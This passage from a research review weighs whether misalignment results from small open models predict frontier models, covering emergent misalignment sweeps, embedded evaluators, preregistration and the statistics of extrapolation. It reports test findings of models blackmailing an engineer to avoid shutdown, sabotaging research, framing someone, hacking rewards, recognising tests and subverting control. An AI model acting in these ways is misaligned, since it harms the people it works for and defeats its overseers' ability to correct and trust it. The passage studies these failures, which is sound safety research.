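A failed replication in open models does not show that Anthropic's result was wrong. Golechha and colleagues note that their three cheats were easy to memorise, that they skipped several stages of normal post-training, and that they did not know enough about Anthropic's training to copy it. They also had to change the tests, because the original graders sometimes marked garbled or evasive answers as misaligned and one test required decoding a cipher, which most open models could not do. These changes were sensible, but they mean that the rates for open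 models cannot be compared directly with those for Anthropic's.

Open models do let researchers test whether findings from small models hold in larger ones. Africa and Mani came close to such a test when they moved from models of 7–20B parameters to 70B, but they had not registered a prediction, and the training recipe changed along with the size. The effect of consistency training on reward hacking reversed at 70B. Consistency training also reduced learned spurious correlations more often at 70B, and sycophancy remained hard to remove at both scales. A prediction that the 7–20B results would hold at 70B would have been right about some behaviours and badly wrong about reward hacking.

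### Alignment training on production models

Developers have also tried alignment methods on models much closer to the frontier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They measured how often a model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

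Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Training on 3 million tokens of a different dataset, in which the assistant advised users facing their own dilemmas, worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the best earlier dataset.

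Anthropic then applied these methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 took none of the misaligned actions in these tests. The result in this larger model agreed with the experiments on smaller ones. But Anthropic improved other training data, environments and rewards at the same time, and there is no copy of Opus 4.5 trained without the new methods. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

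Later models may also find the tests easier to recognise. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have read about them, but each new model is more likely to have done so. A good score on a familiar test can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar dilemmas, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations very different from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

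OpenAI's closest study has a better control but does not compare model sizes, so it cannot show whether its results depend on scale. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a realistic post-training run. The resulting model beat a baseline with the same starting point and the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on the traits in health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere.

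In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on inaccurate medical advice. One had been through the beneficial training, and the other had received no reinforcement learning. The first kept much more of its alignment on questions unrelated to health, though the team cautions that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of this protection. Either explanation is a problem for forecasts from small open models, because a frontier model's susceptibility would depend on post-training that the sweep had not varied.

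Other results have not yet been tested on larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, and the best methods reduced all ten. Anthropic says that it did not check whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that it plans further work on production-grade models. Anthropic's October 2026 search for training data that causes misalignment also used a small research model. Its findings would be a natural basis for a prediction about larger models.

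### Why outsiders cannot run the test

Outside researchers cannot do most work on a model's internals when its weights are closed. OpenAI could find and steer the persona features it describes in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) because GPT-4o is its own model. An outside team can fine-tune some closed models through a paid service and test the resulting models with prompts, but it cannot extract or ablate directions in their activations.

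A second problem is that fine-tuning services may return only the finished model. Without intermediate checkpoints, a team cannot compare models at the point where each has learned the narrow task equally well, so Schreiber and Goldstein had to use a lower learning rate for GPT-4o instead.

A successful test would be hard to interpret because developers keep model sizes secret. A team can see that one product is more capable than another, but not whether it has twice or 20 times as many parameters. This is unlikely to change soon, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive.

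Published results are also a biased sample. Some researchers say they tried and failed to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, and never published those attempts. Developers have additional reasons to withhold results about their own products.

Selective publication can make a small-model effect look bigger than it is. Suppose harmful training adds 3 percentage points of misalignment, each experiment measures this with a standard error of 2 points, and teams publish only statistically significant increases. An estimate must then exceed 3.9 points to be published. About a third of the experiments would qualify, and their average estimate would be 5.2 points. A frontier model with the same true effect of 3 points would then seem less affected than the small ones.

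### What embedded evaluators can see

Access improved in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. The three reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

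On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require redactions.

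Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how they depended on the missing material. Under the same arrangement, readers of a sweep test might learn whether a prediction held, but not the model's size or training recipe.

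OpenAI's programme followed in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

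Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce's staff six weeks, from early December, to use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning and review some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a board committee will receive the full report. The agreement covers existing models and tests, and does not provide for training matched models at several sizes.

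Apollo Research's project comes closer to what a sweep test needs. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, whose remit includes whether training itself encourages models to subvert attempts to control them. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining only the final checkpoint misses problems that arise earlier in development. Access to intermediate checkpoints would also help a sweep test.

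### A preregistered test

Golechha and colleagues argue that researchers need principled ways to predict whether work on a model organism will be useful for future models. Preregistering each experiment, by filing the prediction and analysis plan before running it, would put this into practice. An embedded evaluator could hold the file, run or supervise the experiment, and report the outcome even if the developer kept the model's size secret.

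The prediction needs a direction of change and a range. For example, a team might use its small-model results to predict that training on bad medical advice will raise the rate of misaligned answers in a larger model by 5 to 30 percentage points over a harmless control. It could also predict that ablating the misalignment direction will remove at least half of this increase. The second prediction tests the mechanism and might fail even if the first succeeds.

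The training recipe has to match between the small and large models, as in a sweep within one family. Researchers should fix it in advance, along with the questions, the judge and the score cut-offs. The large model also needs its own harmless control.

Moving from Qwen2.5-32B to a closed frontier model changes the size, the pretraining data and the post-training all at once. Running the experiment on a small model that the same developer built in the same way would help separate size from the other two changes. If the effect were missing in that small model, this would point to the developer's data or post-training. If it were present in the small model and missing only in the large one, size would be the more likely explanation.

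Finally, the plan has to say which results would count as failure. With a predicted increase of 5 to 30 points, the verdict could depend on the 95% confidence interval for the measured increase:

| Interval for the increase, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 8 to 14 | The prediction holds |
| 1.6 to 4.4 | The direction is right but the effect is too small, so the prediction fails |
| 35 to 45 | The effect is too large, so the prediction fails |
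| −1.3 to 7.3 | Inconclusive |

The second and fourth rows could come from the same observed rates, 4% after harmful training and 1% in the control. With 1,000 independent answers per condition, the interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points, and the prediction fails. With 100 answers, it runs from −1.3 to 7.3 points, and the team learns very little. If the plan set no minimum sample size, the team could describe the smaller experiment as consistent with its prediction. Real experiments would need more answers because theirs are not fully independent.

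Researchers can practice such tests using only open models. A team could study Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B and record its predictions for 32B and 72B before training those two models. Repeated failure within one open family would be a strong reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate much further, though success would not guarantee a correct forecast for a frontier model.

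## How far a trend within one family can be extrapolated

Predicting Qwen2.5-72B from the smaller Qwen2.5 models is a short step, little more than a doubling from 32B. Claims about frontier models reach much further. From 0.5B to 32B, size grows by a factor of 64, or 1.8 powers of ten. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the fine-tuning comparison, has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as the 32B model, so it lies another 1.3 powers of ten beyond the range. (By active parameters it would be barely outside, so even the distance depends on the choice of axis.)

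### A straight line through six sizes

Suppose a team measures a score y, such as the percentage of misaligned answers, at six sizes of Qwen2.5. It plots y against x, the base-10 logarithm of the size in billions of parameters, and fits a straight line. The team now wants a range that should contain the score of one new model at position x\* with 95% confidence. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* explains the standard formula, which for a single predictor is

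ŷ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x\* − x̄)² / Sxx)

ŷ is the height of the line at x\*, n is the number of sizes, x̄ is the average of their x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The residual standard deviation s is roughly how far the measured scores lie from the line. The multiplier t widens the interval to account for estimating s from so few points, and is 2.776 for six sizes. Under the root, the 1 covers chance variation in the new model, 1/n covers uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term covers uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x\* is from x̄.

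1. The x values for 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B are −0.301, 0.176, 0.477, 0.845, 1.146 and 1.505. Their average is 0.641, and Sxx is 2.174.
2. At 32B, the root is √(1 + 0.167 + 0.343) = 1.229. Multiplied by 2.776, this gives 3.4 residual standard deviations either side of the line.
3. At 671B, x\* is 2.827 and the root is √(1 + 0.167 + 2.197) = 1.834, which gives 5.1.

With a residual standard deviation of two percentage points, the forecast for 671B would be uncertain by about ten points, or 5.1 standard deviations, in each direction. Adding the 72B model to the fit reduces this to 3.9 standard deviations. With only the three sizes of Gemma 2, it would be about 34 standard deviations, because the critical value of t rises to 12.7 and the sizes span a shorter range.

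A line fitted to the probe scores that Manek reported for six Qwen2.5 models is almost flat, with a residual standard deviation of 0.047. Extrapolated to 671B parameters, it predicts an AUROC of 0.73, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.97, which runs from chance to almost perfect separation.

Some sizes affect the forecast far more than others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, point out that a prediction from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights

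h = 1/n + (x\* − x̄)(x − x̄) / Sxx

For a forecast at 671B, the weights on the models' measured rates are −0.78 at 0.5B, −0.30 at 1.5B, 0.00 at 3B, 0.37 at 7B, 0.67 at 14B and 1.03 at 32B. If a judge mistakes muddled answers for malicious ones and overstates the 0.5B model's rate by 3 points, the forecast falls by 2.3 points. The same error at 3B would hardly change the forecast. This is a problem for misalignment sweeps because the smallest model has the second-largest weight in absolute value and is often the hardest to score.

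All of this assumes that the trend is a straight line. Penn State recommends the formula only within the range of the data, and OpenStax's *Predictions and Prediction Intervals* explains why, using boys' heights. A line may fit well from age 3 to 10, but using it to predict height at 25 would be a mistake.

Misalignment rates have the same problem, since they cannot rise above 100%. In an invented family, the rate is 2% at 0.5B and 10% at 32B. A straight line through these points gives 16% at 671B, while an S-shaped curve, which is straight on the log-odds scale, gives 28%. At 4B, the two predict 6.0% and 4.5%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred answers. A curve that levels off after 32B would also be hard to distinguish from either. The prediction interval does not include this uncertainty about the curve's shape.

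### Rare behaviour in small samples

A sweep can also miss rare behaviour. The main test in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* collects 720 completions per model. If a model's true rate of misaligned completions is p and the completions are independent, the chance that none of the 720 is misaligned is (1 − p)⁷²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/720, or 0.4%. Finding no misaligned completions is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean about 4,000 misaligned answers to a million similar questions.

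The test used three completions for each of 240 prompts, so the completions are not fully independent. If the three completions to a prompt always agreed, the test would have only 240 independent results, and the limit would be 3/240, or 1.25%. Adding prompts would lower the limit more reliably than adding completions of the same prompts.

A rare behaviour can seem to start at a certain model size even when its rate rises steadily with scale. If a misalignment rate grows in proportion to model size and reaches 2% at 32B, it is 0.03% at 0.5B and 0.09% at 1.5B. With 720 independent answers per model, the 0.5B model has an 80% chance of showing no misalignment, and the 1.5B model about 50%. A team that saw none in either model could easily conclude that the behaviour begins at 3B, although the assumed rate is above zero at every size.

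Counting bad answers wastes information, because a model that answers safely may still have had a measurable chance of answering harmfully. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate that chance for each query and use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set. They convert each probability p to a score ψ = −log(−log p). The highest scores grow roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the researchers fit a line to the top ten and extend it.

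When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. It does less well in some settings, and because it uses only ten scores, it is sensitive to which queries are in the test. It extrapolates over the number of queries to a single model, not over model size, but a sweep could use it at each size to compare small models that show no misbehaviour in an ordinary test.

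### Real thresholds and thresholds produced by measurement

The debate over whether large models can surprise researchers began with ordinary abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) set the terms of that debate by calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and researchers can't predict it from those models.

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p and a task requires L correct tokens in a row, its accuracy is about p to the power L. For L = 5, raising p in even steps from 0.5 to 0.9 gives accuracies of 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, so steady improvement on each token can look like a sudden jump in the score.

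"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities it examined in BIG-Bench, a large set of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The sudden jumps in performance disappeared when one model family was given a graded score instead. When smaller GPT-3 models were tested on more arithmetic problems, their accuracy was above chance, not zero.

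Misalignment scores can produce the same illusion. Take the cut-off that Betley and colleagues used, an alignment score below 30. Suppose that each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and that the average falls by 10 points from one size to the next:

| Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.003% |
| 80 | 0.04% |
| 70 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 2.3% |
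| 50 | 9.1% |

In a graph of the right-hand column, the first two or three models look safe and then the values rise sharply, while the average falls steadily. Real scores probably don't follow a bell curve, since most answers are either harmless or plainly bad, but a sweep should still report the full distribution as well as the share below a cut-off.

An all-or-nothing scoring cutoff does not fully explain the proposed 200B threshold for insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that the same models count as misaligned whether the test compares average scores or proportions. But to count a model as misaligned, the paper requires a significant result with both random seeds, which is another all-or-nothing rule.

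Better measurement does not remove every threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replied to Schaeffer's team by scoring training checkpoints with graded measures, including one the team had used. Performance on two knowledge tests still began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with parts of both positions. They trained hundreds of small transformers on addition with different random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could add longer numbers than they had seen in training and those that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A sweep with one run per size could show a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on the seed.

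The same split appeared in a real model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after its last attention layer and output layer were reset in 80 different ways and each copy was trained on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of copies stayed near 0% accuracy because it never learned the answer format, while the other reached 25% or more. The 1.5B model consistently scored around 25% or above. The two groups at 0.5B also appeared under a graded measure, so scoring by accuracy did not create them. There also seems to be a real minimum size, since one-layer models failed on longer sums however wide they were.

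If emergent misalignment behaves this way, a rule that requires two significant seeds puts the threshold too high. A model that becomes misaligned in half of all training runs would satisfy the rule only a quarter of the time. Three models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study were significant with only one of two seeds. That is consistent with misalignment varying between runs, but all three had positive deltas with both seeds, so noisy measurement explains the results at least as well. Training with ten or more seeds at two or three model sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

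### Whether results after pretraining follow a trend

Misalignment is a downstream result, which means it is measured on tasks rather than on the prediction of ordinary text. Researchers disagree about whether downstream results are predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

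Small changes in method could also change the kind of trend found. Accuracy on one set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. Another task seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models covered too narrow a range of scales. A sweep from 7B to 14B could miss a real trend for the same reason.

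By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula accurately relates benchmark accuracy to training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) studies finer-grained quantities that change smoothly during training and can stand in for accuracy. In one example, it used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, with a typical error of about 0.02.

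That is an extrapolation of about 18 times in compute, close to the 21-fold increase in parameters from 32B to 671B. But it follows one model through one training run, so architecture, size and data stay the same. These results make it plausible that a carefully chosen measure of misalignment could follow a trend, but they don't show that the percentage of misaligned answers does.

### Arguments for extrapolation

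Models in one family are trained similarly, which is the main reason to expect a trend to continue. The best evidence that small models can be informative comes from pretraining loss. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

Earlier researchers had found that such small models gave unreliable trends. According to the 2026 paper, the models were badly tuned. Testing 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size showed no reliable trend, but testing 256 gave an accurate one. Small models were also more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If so, the irregular results of many misalignment sweeps could come from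 testing one or two learning rates per size.

The same paper shows limits to this argument. Even for loss, predictions from independent samples of the same experiments agreed near the data but diverged further out. When the team compared two transformer designs, its prediction of which would do better at very large scale depended on whether it assumed that both would eventually reach the same loss. Inferring ability from loss also requires the same pretraining data, so the argument supports extrapolation within a family much more than from Qwen2.5 to another developer's frontier model. It is also not obvious what "well tuned" would mean for misalignment, since the settings that teach the narrow task best may not be the ones that cause the most misbehaviour elsewhere.

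A second reason to extrapolate is that models' internal representations and errors may become more alike as the models grow, as studies cited by Hägele and colleagues suggest. If so, a misalignment direction found in a 32B model has a reasonable chance of having a counterpart in a 671B model. But the same evidence implies that small models are less like large ones, so it supports extrapolating from the largest models in a sweep more than from the smallest.

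Some evidence suggests that misalignment itself converges. In 2025, Arturi and colleagues found that different harmful fine-tuning tasks changed models' weights in a shared subspace. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* objects that they studied only 7B and 8B models, sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code. The result may still hold for other harmful data, which does affect models of that size.

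Some effects recur across families. Harmful medical advice, for example, affected all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's open models. An effect that appears in four families is less likely to depend on one developer's choices, so it will probably also occur in a fifth, but its strength there is harder to predict because families differ so much.

In their exchange over *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein prefers measured trends to thought experiments, while RobertM objects that small models may fail only because they lack ability. These positions are compatible, since a weak trend may be the best evidence available without being a reliable basis for extrapolation.

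### Arguments against extrapolation

RobertM's objection applies most strongly to misbehaviour that requires skill. To sabotage a project unnoticed, a model may have to recognise when it is being tested, keep a plan in mind and carry out many steps. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes a 20-step plan with probability p²⁰. That is 1% for p = 0.8, 36% for 0.95 and 82% for 0.99.

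Schaeffer's team used this formula to attribute apparent thresholds to all-or-nothing scoring. That scoring is appropriate here because a completed act of sabotage does much more damage than a failed attempt, so the jump in harm is real even if the underlying skill grows smoothly. The formula also suggests a partial answer to the objection. Researchers can measure the success rate at individual steps in small models, where it is high enough to observe, and forecast that instead of the rate of completed plans. They would then have to check whether errors at different steps are independent and whether larger models attempt the plan at all.

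In the synthetic experiment by Hägele and colleagues, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions depended on model size, since small models followed the optimiser's path up to a point and then got stuck. The evidence is less clear for recognising tests, because the proposed power law for evaluation awareness fails in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. A model's size is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it can recognise tests.

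A second difference is that frontier models go through far more reinforcement learning than the small models in most sweeps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links multi-step planning in recent reasoning models to large-scale reinforcement learning and to search while answering. Such training could make a misbehaving model more capable, but training on good behaviour could also make a model harder to corrupt. A size trend from fine-tuning on harmful answers does not include either effect. Researchers can study reinforcement learning directly in open models, as Golechha and colleagues did.

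Training can also change which kind of error matters most. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model that fails to learn its training objective and one that learns a wrong objective well. They expect the first kind of error, along with random inconsistency, to shrink as models become more capable, which would leave mistakes in the objective as the main source of trouble. They believe their own tasks, which had clear right answers, involved no meaningful mistake of this kind. A trend measured on such tasks would therefore not show a problem that grows in importance as other errors disappear.

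Misalignment that researchers induce may also differ from misalignment that arises by itself. In a sweep, researchers choose the harmful data and often adjust the training until the behaviour appears, so the result measures how easily a model can be made misaligned rather than how likely ordinary training is to misalign it. The two could change in opposite directions as models grow. Larger models might learn more from each harmful example, while their developers also filter data and test more carefully. The way a behaviour is induced can matter even at a single size. Lie detectors that worked on prompted lies often failed on lies that models had been trained to tell.

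MacDiarmid's reward-hacking experiment at Anthropic is the best reply to this objection, because its models became broadly misaligned without any training examples of the wider misbehaviour. But the researchers had told the models about the cheats. The experiment makes induced misalignment more relevant to real training, but it doesn't show how to convert rates of induced misalignment into rates for real training.

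At least one finding from small models also seems not to have held at larger sizes. Rim and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning weakened the safety of mixture-of-experts models less than that of dense ones. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this holds at small scale, but the two models with consistent emergent misalignment, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, are both mixtures of experts. The studies measured different kinds of harm, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, a developer who chose the architecture for its apparent safety in small models could have been badly misled.

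### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

A sweep best supports the claim that a behaviour exists at the sizes tested. This claim requires a harmless control, enough answers and a scoring method that humans have checked, but no assumption about the shape of a curve. One well-run experiment at 14B is enough to show that a 14B model can become misaligned. Showing that a behaviour is absent is harder, so a result of zero should come with an upper limit on the behaviour's rate, such as the 0.4% above.

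The strength of the evidence for a trend's direction within the tested range depends heavily on the number of sizes. If size has no effect and the results are ordered by chance, results from three models will still rise or fall steadily one time in three, and results from six models one time in 360. The evidence is stronger if each size is run with several seeds and the direction is the same at several learning rates. A claim about the direction applies to one family, one kind of training data and one measure, and extending it to larger models in that family is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

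Showing that a mechanism persists takes more evidence than showing that a behaviour persists, because similar behaviour can have different causes. It requires causal tests with matched controls at every size, and the evidence for emergent misalignment does not yet include a full set of these. If a direction has the same effect at 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B, it is a sensible first thing to look for at 72B. But the larger model may also have other mechanisms, and finding this direction would not rule them out.

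A numerical forecast is the hardest claim to support because it requires everything above, plus the right curve, an adequate measure of scale, and similar training beyond the observed range. Even if all of those assumptions hold, a forecast for a 671B model from six sizes of Qwen2.5 has an interval of ±5.1 residual standard deviations. For a 72B model, the interval is ±3.8.
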